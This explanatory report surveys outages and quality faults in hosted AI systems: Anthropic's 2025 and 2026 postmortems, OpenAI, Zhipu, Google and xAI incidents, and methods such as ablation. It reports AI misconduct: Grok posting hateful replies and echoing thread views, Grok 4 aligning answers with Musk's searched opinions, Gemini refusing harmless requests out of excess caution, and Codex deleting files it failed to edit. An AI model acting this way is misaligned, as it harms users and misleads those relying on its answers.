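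Other outages followed within days. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a half-hour failure at United Airlines and a router problem at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that led to more than 12,000 cancelled flights. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for delayed payments, and Apple blamed an internal update for its disruption. On 17 November an internal network for classified information at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down. The authorities said they did not believe cyberattacks were responsible.

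Some officials blamed rushed security patches instead. AI models had found thousands of software vulnerabilities in the preceding months, and organisations were hurrying to fix them before attackers could use them. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that Bank of America had assigned 3,000 of its own staff to this work and hired 1,000 contractors. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA and bank outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also blamed patching for the NSA's trouble. Singh, in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, as saying, "I suspect that is what occurred here."

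The patch explanation does not fit every case. Microsoft had released its fix over several weeks, and the company denied that AI was involved. Head Topics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott* notes that it did not immediately say what the fix was for. The NSA attributed its outage to scheduled routine maintenance, which might or might not have included patches. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, blamed new technology on top of "really old computer systems", according to Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*. The case for the patch explanation is strongest for the NSA and the banks, but it rests on officials' statements, not a published technical report. The problems with the FAA's router and Microsoft's gateways seem to be separate accidents that happened in the same week.

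Staged release, however, conflicts with the pressure to patch quickly. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit known flaws in the meantime. In the example of a million machines, the staged plan leaves 990,000 of them without the patch for the first hour and 900,000 for the second, a total of 1.89 million machine-hours of exposure that a global push would avoid. If one patch in a hundred is faulty and engineers catch each fault within an hour, staging prevents an average of 9,900 machine-hours of failure per patch. Whether staging is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is during those two hours and how much worse a break-in is than a crash. A two-hour delay seems acceptable for most patches, but perhaps not for one that fixes a flaw attackers are already using.

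### One model for every user

A company that hosts a chatbot on its own servers can make the same kind of mistake. One system prompt, routing rule or file of weights may serve every user, so a faulty change can reach all of them at once. A prompt can also look harmless because, like CrowdStrike's rules, it is data rather than code, and a company that tests its code thoroughly may check a new sentence in the prompt much less.

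A faulty update to a hosted model is usually easier to repair than CrowdStrike's was. The model runs on the operator's servers, so the operator can restore an older version there, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and nobody has to visit crashed computers. Microsoft's outage showed that central repair can also be slow, especially if the change is old or the servers have no spare capacity. If the model is an agent, a rollback does not unsend messages it has already sent or recover files it has already deleted.

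Google's plan to let requests through when a check breaks would also need care in an AI system. This is sensible for usage limits, because a short period without them does little damage. But if a company did the same with a filter for dangerous requests, a crash in the filter would remove the protection for everyone, and users would probably not complain.

The comparison with these outages is weakest on detection. Cloudflare's automated test registered the errors within minutes because a web server that fails sends back an error code. A chatbot that gives worse answers sends them back as normal, much as Cloudflare's old routing program sent back scores of zero. The fault can therefore last much longer, and affect many requests even if it reaches only a small share of them at a time. Anthropic's misrouting in August 2025 affected only 0.8% of requests to one model at first, but the fix came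 30 days later. Even if the share had stayed at 0.8%, the misrouting would have affected as many requests, assuming steady traffic, as a total failure of that model lasting almost six hours.

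## AI companies' reports on faults in the servers that run models

In August and September 2025, three separate faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse. Users began complaining in early August, and the company published a full postmortem on 17 September. With dates, percentages and extracts from the code, it shows in unusual detail how a hosted model can get worse without being retrained.

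Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each kind of chip needs its own version of the code. Customers can use Claude through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Two of the three faults occurred only on Anthropic's servers with Google's chips, known as TPUs.

| Fault | Claude models | Dates in 2025 | What users got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router sent short conversations to long-context servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September; the fix reached the last cloud by 18 September | Worse answers |
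| Misconfigured TPU servers | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; 25 August to 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors in code |
| Compiler defect in the choice of tokens | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August to 4 September; to 12 September for Opus 3 | Unlikely words, because the best candidate sometimes vanished |

### Misrouted requests and stray characters

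On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way the system spreads requests across servers. The change was unrelated to the routing mistake, but it sent many more short conversations to the wrong servers. Within about two days, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests rose from 0.8% to its peak of 16%. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. The share never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

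Some users were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that the router tended to send later messages in a conversation to the same server as the earlier ones. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations of 50 messages each, with 0.8% of messages misrouted, about a third of the conversations would include at least one poor answer if the router chose a server afresh for each message. If it always kept a conversation on the same server, eight conversations would be poor throughout and the other 992 would be unaffected. The second pattern is harder to recognise from complaints because a few people report severe problems while nearly everyone else sees nothing wrong.

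Anthropic did not explain why servers set up for long conversations answered short ones badly. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, guessed that these servers ran a model with somewhat different training. If so, misrouted users got answers from a model with different weights, although the fault was still in the routing. Kellogg appreciated the details Anthropic gave but called them "the minimum level of transparency".

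The stray characters came from a setting that engineers deployed to the TPU servers on 25 August. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so the answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle. Anthropic had said in an earlier notice, which Willison quoted, that an update to the software that runs the model caused problems with Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. The dates match, so the notice probably describes the same fault. If so, the company withdrew the update from Opus 4.1 about five days before it withdrew the faulty setting from Sonnet 4.

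### How a workaround hid the compiler fault

Anthropic's code uses top-p sampling to exclude the least likely tokens before choosing each one. It ranks all the tokens by probability, adds up the probabilities from the top until the total reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and ignores the rest. The model is too large for one chip, so the ranking has to combine numbers from tens of chips or more, which takes time.

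In December 2024 engineers noticed that the TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. They added a workaround for this case.

In August 2025 the engineers traced the loss to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. The model computed its probabilities in 16 bits, but part of the chip is built for 32-bit numbers, and by default the compiler converts some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Suppose, for example, that the best token has a probability of 0.3337. Near that value the 16-bit format can only represent values about 0.002 apart, so it rounds the probability to 0.3340. If one operation records 0.3340 as the highest value, and another, working in 32 bits, keeps only tokens that reach it, the best token falls short by 0.0003 and is dropped. The compiler was working as designed,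 but the engineers had not allowed for this default setting.

Anthropic deployed the rewrite on 26 August, according to the more detailed account in its postmortem, which elsewhere gives 25 August. The rewrite removed both the mismatch and the workaround, and so exposed the compiler defect. The defect affected the approximate search that the code used to find the most likely tokens. This kind of search is faster than an exact one and may make mistakes among the least likely tokens, where they hardly matter. With the defect, it could miss the most likely token of all.

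The defect appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chip handles together), and depended on which operations ran before and after the search. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users made complaints that fitted the fault. It could not reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution. The engineers also switched to the exact search after finding that it was no longer as slow as it had been. This had largely removed the original reason for the risky shortcut, but apparently nobody had rechecked it.

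Programmers outside the company argued about the lesson. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by the "apparent absence of unit tests". A unit test automatically runs one small piece of code and compares the result with a known answer. His criticism is reasonable, because an ordinary processor could give the right answer to "which token is most likely?" But a defect that appears or disappears depending on the batch size and neighbouring operations could pass a small test many times, so a unit test would have helped only if it covered the conditions in which the servers ran.

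Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind asked in the same article whether running on three kinds of hardware is worth the effect on development speed and customers. Using three kinds created more places for faults to occur, but it also kept the two TPU faults from reaching people who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's clouds.

### Why detection took weeks

Users constantly complain about chatbots' quality, and Willison notes that these complaints often prove unfounded. In early August Anthropic could not distinguish the new complaints from the usual variation. It opened an investigation only in late August, after the complaints had persisted and become more frequent.

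The company's tests did not detect the decline. It said it had relied "too heavily on noisy evaluations". Noise can hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of a test's questions correctly, and a fault makes half of those correct answers wrong on the requests it affects. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the score drops by about 0.3 points. The standard error of the difference between two runs of *n* questions each is the square root of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / *n*. For a drop of 0.3 points to exceed two standard errors, engineers would need to ask about 125,000 questions before the fault and as many after it. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the score drops by 6.4 points, and about 300 questions in each run would be enough.

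Whenever engineers change how a model runs, they have to judge whether small differences in benchmark scores indicate a fault. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes storing part of a model's working memory with half as many bits. One benchmark score fell from 80.29 to 79.29, others rose or barely changed, and Cloudflare called the two versions indistinguishable. That conclusion is reasonable given all the results, but a fault that lowered one benchmark score by one point would produce the same pattern.

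Claude's ability to recover from mistakes made the faults harder to detect. A test that scores only the final answer will pass a model that writes one absurd word and then continues correctly, though a user would notice the word. Tests can also miss a fault if they bypass the broken part of the system. For example, a model can do well in an evaluation on a correctly assigned server while the router sends live requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic has promised to run its quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, partly to catch routing errors like this one.

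The three faults caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and they all overlapped for about a week at the end of August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, because the change looked like standard maintenance.

Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not look through bad answers to find what they had in common. The company therefore has to depend on people reporting bad answers, and says it will build tools to investigate these reports while protecting users' privacy.

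Early notices about server faults are provisional, and Anthropic's public account changed as the company learned more. *Model output quality* (2025) listed two faults on 9 September, added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second on 12 September, and linked on 17 September to the postmortem, which describes three faults. The first note stated that the second fault had affected Sonnet 4, whereas the postmortem treats this as possible but unproven.

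Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, apologised publicly and said the company had also had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. When he worked at Google, he had said that how to divide responsibility for model quality was an unsolved problem.

### Gibberish and a broken switch at OpenAI

On 20 February 2024 ChatGPT began to answer ordinary questions with nonsense. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimisation had introduced a bug into the step where the model picks the numbers that stand for tokens. The model picked slightly wrong numbers, and so produced meaningless sequences of words, because inference kernels, the small programs that carry out its calculations on a graphics chip, gave wrong results on certain configurations of chips.

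The fault resembles Anthropic's compiler defect. Both followed engineers' attempts to make the system better or faster, and in both the arithmetic failed only on some hardware set-ups. But gibberish is much easier to notice than a slight loss of quality, and OpenAI marked the problem as identified seven minutes after announcing its investigation.

OpenAI's explanation was only a few sentences long and did not name the optimisation, the chips or the share of conversations affected. In *Can someone explain to me what went wrong with ChatGPT*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one person wondered whether the model had chosen the wrong tokens or something else had gone wrong. Someone who tried to help misread "kernel" as the core of an operating system and could only speculate about the rest.

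A different part of OpenAI's system failed at the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. VentureBeat explains that an automatic router in the new ChatGPT assigned each prompt to one of four versions of GPT-5 and could add a "thinking" mode for harder problems. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for "a chunk of the day", and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Every version of the model may have been working properly, but some users presumably got answers from the wrong one, as with Anthropic's misrouting.

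Altman did not say what caused the failure or how many people it affected. In the same post he announced changes to the boundary at which the switcher chooses between models, which was a design change rather than a repair. He also promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Users who were disappointed on launch day could not tell how much of their disappointment was due to the fault. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) suggests another reason, that AI companies had raised expectations so high that a more modest release was bound to let people down.

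Like Anthropic's network fault, the OpenAI failures that produced no answer ended quickly. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025) reports that in February 2025 a misconfigured internal experiment flooded the company's servers with traffic and left many users with blank responses. The episode lasted 91 minutes. OpenAI's *Elevated errors on ChatGPT* (2024) reports that in June 2024 engineers rolled back a change because of a problem in the software that runs the model, and the rollback overloaded another service. At one point most requests failed, but service was back to normal in under two and a half hours.

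### Answers that reach the wrong person

Servers that run models share memory and connections among many users to reduce costs, and a mistake in the sharing can show one person's data to another. This happened to ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the problem to redis-py, an open-source library that connects Python servers to Redis, a fast store for frequently used data.

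ChatGPT's server kept a pool of connections to Redis. It sent each request over a connection, read the answer, and returned the connection to the pool. If a request was cancelled after it was sent but before its answer was read, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request on that connection received it. Usually the answer was the wrong type of data and caused an error. Sometimes the type matched, and the server treated another person's information as valid.

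The fault had no visible effect until 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, when a change OpenAI made to its server caused a surge in cancelled requests. Some users then saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, and later found that the fault might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The details included names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. The company believes that very few people's details were seen, since a subscriber would have had to open a misdirected e-mail or visit a particular account page in that window. It added a check that data from the store belongs to the user who requested it.

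Google had a similar fault two and a half years later. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) describe a problem discovered on 23 September 2025 in Vertex AI, the service through which Google's customers use many companies' models. Some proxies, programs that pass requests along, mishandled requests with one uncommon header, so the answer to one request was sent as the answer to the next. Claude, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models were among those affected, but Google's own Gemini was not. Google repaired the service for Claude within three days and for everything else within five. Google referred to "a limited amount of responses" but gave no figure.

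A similar problem can occur in the chips' memory. While a model writes an answer, the server stores intermediate results for all the text so far in the KV cache, so that the model need not process the whole conversation again for every token. In 2026, some users of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, got garbled text, repetition and rare characters during long programming tasks. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a second-hand summary of the company's post, the engineers could not reproduce the fault at first because it appeared only under heavy load.

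After weeks of work, they found that the system sometimes reused a piece of cache memory too early. One group of machines read each prompt and wrote its results into the cache, and another group used those results to compose the answer. When a request ended early, the second group could hand the memory to a new request while the first group was still writing to it. The fix made the second group wait for a signal that all writing had finished.

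The engineers also found a way to detect the problem using figures the servers already collect. To save time, many servers use a quick method to draft several tokens ahead, which the main model then accepts or rejects. The model rejected unusually many drafted tokens when the cache held the wrong contents, and accepted unusually many when it fell into repetition. Zhipu's servers now monitor the acceptance rate and abort an answer when the rate looks suspicious. This doesn't require judging whether the answer is good. But it only catches faults that affect the drafting, so it would probably have missed a request sent to the wrong server if that server was healthy.

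Cloudflare, which also hosts GLM models, guards its cache by labelling each page of memory and changing the label whenever the page is reassigned. Its servers compare labels before reading a page and abort the request if they don't match. Cloudflare explains that at its volume "even a one-in-a-billion mistake would show up regularly", and found that the check reduced speed by less than 1%. The check is still optional, but the company is working towards turning it on everywhere.

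### Complaints with no single cause

Users of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, began to complain around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. The team investigated thoroughly and found no single fault to blame. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo with the Codex team, 2025) reports that the company's main product figures had shown no sign of a problem.

The team assigned engineers to the question for a week. It moved all OpenAI employees to the same set-up as outside customers and removed more than 60 feature flags to reduce the number of possible causes. It also built statistical models of how many users came back from hour to hour, to see whether this varied with hardware type, software version or time of day. The models gave some support to separate tests in which older hardware did slightly worse, and the team took that hardware out of service.

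A more definite fault was a bug in the code that keeps output in a required format by restricting which tokens the model may choose. The bug produced sequences unlike anything in the model's training, and the model sometimes switched language mid-sentence. In one example, an English answer about a program ended in Korean. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Anthropic's misconfigured TPU servers produced a similar symptom from a different cause, so an outsider could not have diagnosed either fault from the text alone.

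Other findings were not coding errors. The assistant did worse in longer conversations, where it had to replace earlier text with summaries, and such conversations were becoming more common. The model also sometimes deleted a file and rewrote it after failing to edit it, which is learned behaviour. Tibo's team concluded that small faults and shifts in behaviour had together caused the complaints. This seems plausible, and a useful warning against blaming the servers for every complaint.

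The investigation may have missed a fault in the part of Codex that runs on users' own computers. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a developer who publishes as johnzfitch claims that this fault was introduced on 1 October 2025, while the complaints were coming in. He reported it with measurements on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. It is unknown how many of the autumn's complaints the fault explains, but it could not have caused any made before October.

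Most later reports give less detail. In May 2026, according to the website article *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, the head of the Codex team announced that engineers had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of worse answers from GPT-5.5, but did not say what the issues were. Anthropic's April 2026 report was long, but it concerned Claude Code and related products, and Anthropic stated that its API, the direct connection for developers, was unaffected. Anthropic's June 2026 notice of error rates around 10% on several models gave times to the minute but no cause. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice of 27 October, opened with only a list of affected services and a promise of further information.

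### What outsiders can check

The claims in these reports that outsiders can test deserve the most confidence. Anthropic published code that reproduces its compiler fault and worked with the compiler's maintainers on a fix. Outsiders cannot check the figures of 0.8%, 16% and 30%, which come from internal logs, or Anthropic's assurance that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The three faults explain the complaints without any deliberate reduction in quality, but they do not rule one out.

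Where the code was public, outsiders added to the companies' accounts. OpenAI praised the maintainers of redis-py for "swiftly addressing the bug", but the engineer selfboot (2023), who followed the discussion on GitHub, found that the repair had taken several attempts. Johnzfitch could look for a fault in Codex because the part that runs on users' computers is open source. Outsiders cannot inspect the router behind GPT-5 or the chip settings that caused the nonsensical output of February 2024.

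Companies also decide whether to publish a report. Anthropic wrote that it does not typically share so much technical detail, but made an exception because of the scope and complexity of the problems. The long reports by Anthropic and the Codex team both followed weeks of public complaints. A fault that made every answer 2% worse might never draw enough complaints to start an investigation, and engineers who found it would be under little pressure to announce it. The number of published postmortems therefore does not show how many faults occurred, and a company that publishes several may be more candid than one that publishes none.

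Security faults are a partial exception. The fault that misdirected Google's answers is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-11915, so other engineers can look it up and cite it. The fault that misrouted Anthropic's requests, which made answers worse but didn't reveal anyone's data, has no such entry.

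## AI companies' reports on faulty instructions, defaults and filters around the model

A server can calculate every token correctly and still return a bad answer if the software around the model gives the model the wrong text. Changing one sentence of that text can change the answer, even when the model's weights stay the same.

The software around the model supplies the system prompt and the conversation history, and it may also set a default limit on how long the model reasons. Some products rewrite the user's request before passing it to a second model, for example by expanding "a dog in a park" into the longer description that works best with an image generator. Others search the web and insert the results into the model's input text, which engineers call retrieval.

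### An unauthorised prompt and a forgotten one

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which replies to people who tag it in posts on Musk's social network X. In mid-May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate. Grok's reply discussed attacks on white farmers and did not mention baseball.

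According to the xAI statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic and bypassed the review process for prompt changes. xAI did not name the person or publish the added text. Grok told users that its prompt required it to accept "white genocide" as real, but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* notes that chatbots' accounts are unreliable because they can invent such details.

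The working test for a software fault is whether the code or setting did what its engineers meant, and here the engineers disagreed. Whoever added the line wanted Grok to use it, though presumably not in replies about baseball, while the company did not want the line at all. xAI could fix its control over who may edit the prompt. It had already had one warning in February, when an employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts, prevent unreviewed edits and set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers.

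These measures did not prevent a worse failure in July. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that handles posts before they reach the model. The update activated deprecated code (old code that developers intend to retire), which added old instructions to Grok's prompt. Grok then praised Hitler, repeated an antisemitic phrase about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 p.m. the next day, 16 hours after the update. Knight Capital's accident also began with a release that reactivated retired code.

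The company's statement, which *Groks instructies* reproduces at length, lists eleven old instructions. Most of them look harmless, such as replying in the language of the post. To find the ones responsible, xAI's engineers used ablation, a method in which they remove parts of a system and see what changes. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three lines that they blamed:

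- Grok should tell it like it is and was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply like a human, keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the post already said.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging replies over its core values and to reinforce any views already in a thread, including hate speech. An instruction to match the tone of a post is harmless when the post is polite, but it can lead the model to write hateful replies in a hateful thread.

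The safeguards from May were poorly suited to this fault. Reviewing edits to the prompt does not catch text that a program adds, and publishing a prompt without that text does not show outsiders everything the model reads. xAI says it tests each new model by itself and then as part of the whole bot, using the kinds of people found on X. But it describes these tests as a step before connecting a new model, and the July update changed the surrounding code. Staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July but left the bot running until the afternoon.

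### Whether the model was at fault

xAI said that the root cause was independent of the underlying language model. An experiment by the New York Times gives this some support, because it shows how far instructions alone can move Grok's answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains that reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. With the prompt of 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right. A version for businesses, without these instructions, answered more neutrally.

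The same experiment shows that the instructions have limits. About a third of the answers moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). This shift was presumably unintended, since Musk had been complaining that Grok was too "woke".

In a post of 12 July, which Maginative (2025) reproduces, Musk blamed the model. He wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the trained model before any instructions. He was writing about how hard it is to avoid both left-wing and Nazi answers, not about the 16 hours in particular, but his remark still suggests that the model played a part. The old instructions did not mention Hitler, so the praise had to come from the trained model, prompted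 by what users wrote. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X.

xAI's removal tests show that the three lines mattered for Grok. They don't show what another model would have done with the same lines. To find out, engineers would have to run the same threads through at least two models, with and without the lines. If only Grok praised Hitler, and only with the lines, then the fault needed both the instructions and Grok's weights.

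xAI also edited Grok's public prompt around the weekend of 4 July, the day Musk announced that the company had improved Grok "significantly". *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the new version told Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes 'MechaHitler,' Twitter Becomes X* blames these lines for the outburst and notes that xAI removed the one about political incorrectness as the trouble grew. The company's statement mentions neither line.

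The removal suggests that somebody at xAI suspected the line at the time. But The Decoder reports that on 15 July the company brought back a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers, which would be strange if its engineers still blamed that permission for the incident. The old instructions were probably the trigger, since they took effect just before the worst replies and the company's tests pointed to them. We don't know how much the public prompt and the training contributed, because xAI published its conclusions without the test results.

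### A search that found the last failure

The July failure led to another one through web search. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the search picked up a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When users asked Grok 4 what it thought about something, it sometimes searched for the views of xAI or Musk and aligned its answer with them.

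The search tool returned real pages and the model used them as information about itself, so this could happen without any code malfunctioning. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that the system prompt did not tell Grok 4 to consult Musk, and that the model did not look up his opinion when someone asked about the best type of mango. The model had therefore learned the habit of searching, and the harmful content came from the web. xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt that told Grok to base its responses on its own analysis and not on what earlier versions had said.

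A rollback cannot fully repair a fault of this kind. xAI could delete its old instructions within a day, but not every page that quoted the results, and any model that searches the web may find those pages.

### A default, a deletion and a word limit

The three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 affected how long the model reasoned, what it remembered and how much it wrote. Anthropic's report covers all three and gives more detail than xAI's about the checks each one passed.

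The first change was to the effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers or acts. Anthropic had set the default to high in February, but the model sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code appeared frozen. Internal tests suggested that medium effort would make the answers slightly worse and the waits much shorter on most tasks. Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March and explained why in a message inside the program. Users could switch back to high, but most didn't, even after the company made the setting more visible, and many complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

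In this case the tests had measured the loss of quality, and Anthropic had judged that the shorter waits were worth it. But a default is a weak way to learn what people want, because most people keep whatever setting they are given.

The second change contained the bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. The servers cache text they have already processed, but they drop a conversation from the cache once it has been idle long enough, and must process all of it again if the user returns. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the extreme example of a user with a 900,000-token conversation, whose next message after an hour's break would use up a large part of their allowance.

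Anthropic's solution was to delete the old reasoning once, when a user came back. From 26 March, a bug kept the deletion instruction on for the rest of the session, so each later request kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the program counted it as a new turn and also deleted the reasoning behind the current step. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach.

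The bug also defeated the purpose of the change, because a cache is useful only if the new request begins with the same text as the last one, and the repeated deletions kept altering that text. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported that their allowances were running out faster than expected.

The code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. None of these exposed the bug, partly because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find, one on the company's internal servers and one that changed how the program displayed reasoning. The second suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the version that customers had. They took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

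Anthropic called the idle session a corner case, but returning to idle sessions was normal for users like Willison. He had 11 Claude Code sessions open when he wrote about the report, and he estimated that he spends more time in sessions he has returned to than in new ones.

The third change was the word limit. Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, so the company told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline on the chosen evaluations, and Anthropic released the limit with the model on 16 April. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April.

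| Change | Dates in 2026 | Bug or decision | Checks it passed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort by default | 4 March to 7 April | Decision | Internal evaluations, which showed a small loss of quality and shorter waits |
| Earlier reasoning deleted every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Bug | Code reviews, unit tests, whole-program tests, automated verification, staff use |
| Limit on words | 16 to 20 April | Decision | Weeks of internal testing and a narrower set of evaluations |

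The bug went through more kinds of checks than either decision did but still reached users. A reviewer who compared the program's behaviour in an idle session with the intended behaviour would have seen the difference immediately.

Outsiders could check parts of this account because Claude Code keeps records on users' computers. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, which found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation, but an audit like this cannot show which change caused which symptom. InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after the withdrawal. The phrases the user quoted differ from the 25- and 100-word limits, so they may be older lines that Anthropic never promised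 to remove.

### Gemini's images and rewritten requests

In February 2024 Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to draw people, three weeks after introducing the feature. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes the outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained that Gemini passed image requests to a separate model, Imagen 2. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players, for example, would not always produce people of one ethnicity. The tuning failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become "way more cautious" over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because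 it treated them as sensitive.

Many users at the time suspected that Gemini was rewriting their requests, adding words such as "diverse" or the names of ethnic groups before Imagen 2 received them. This would explain the pictures well, because an image model asked for "a diverse group of German soldiers in 1943" will draw one, whatever it learned in training about the German army. But Raghavan's post does not mention rewriting, and the word "tuning" could refer to changes in the weights, the instructions or both.

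The repair depends on the cause. If Gemini added the words, engineers could stop it by editing one instruction or having the program skip historical requests, but changing a preference in Imagen 2's weights would require further training. Either way, as far as anyone knows, the pictures did not result from a coding error. The system showed a range of people, as its designers intended, but they had not thought of the cases where it shouldn't. The growing caution is harder to classify because Raghavan did not explain what had changed.

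### Filters on the finished answer

A filter that checks answers can fail by blocking good ones or by letting bad ones through. In July 2025 Grok posted hateful replies on X, and no automatic check stopped them in time. Czopek reports that on the evening of 8 July the Grok account posted that xAI had taken action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This implies the earlier filter was missing, too weak or not connected to the bot, but xAI did not specify which in its longer statement.

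Even a correctly connected filter needs someone to choose the threshold at which it blocks a reply. Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies a day and 1,000 of them are hateful. A filter that catches 95% of the hateful replies and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others will stop 950 bad replies and about 5,000 good ones. Users will complain about the good replies that were blocked. If engineers respond by raising the threshold so that the filter catches only 80% of hateful replies, complaints will fall, but the number of hateful replies that get through will rise from 50 to 200 a day.

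### Removing lines one at a time

xAI and Anthropic both used ablation to find the prompt lines they blamed. Engineers first need test inputs that reproduce the failure, which for xAI were the posts and threads that had drawn the hateful replies. They run the tests with the complete prompt, rerun them with a different single line removed each time, and compare the results. The model's weights stay fixed, so any consistent difference must come from the missing line.

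Removing one line at a time can mislead engineers when lines interact. If either of two lines is enough to cause a failure, removing only one doesn't stop it, so both look harmless. If the failure needs both lines, removing either one stops it, so each looks like the sole cause. Anthropic said that its word limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so such interactions happen in practice. Engineers could test every combination, but eleven lines would give 2,048 of them.

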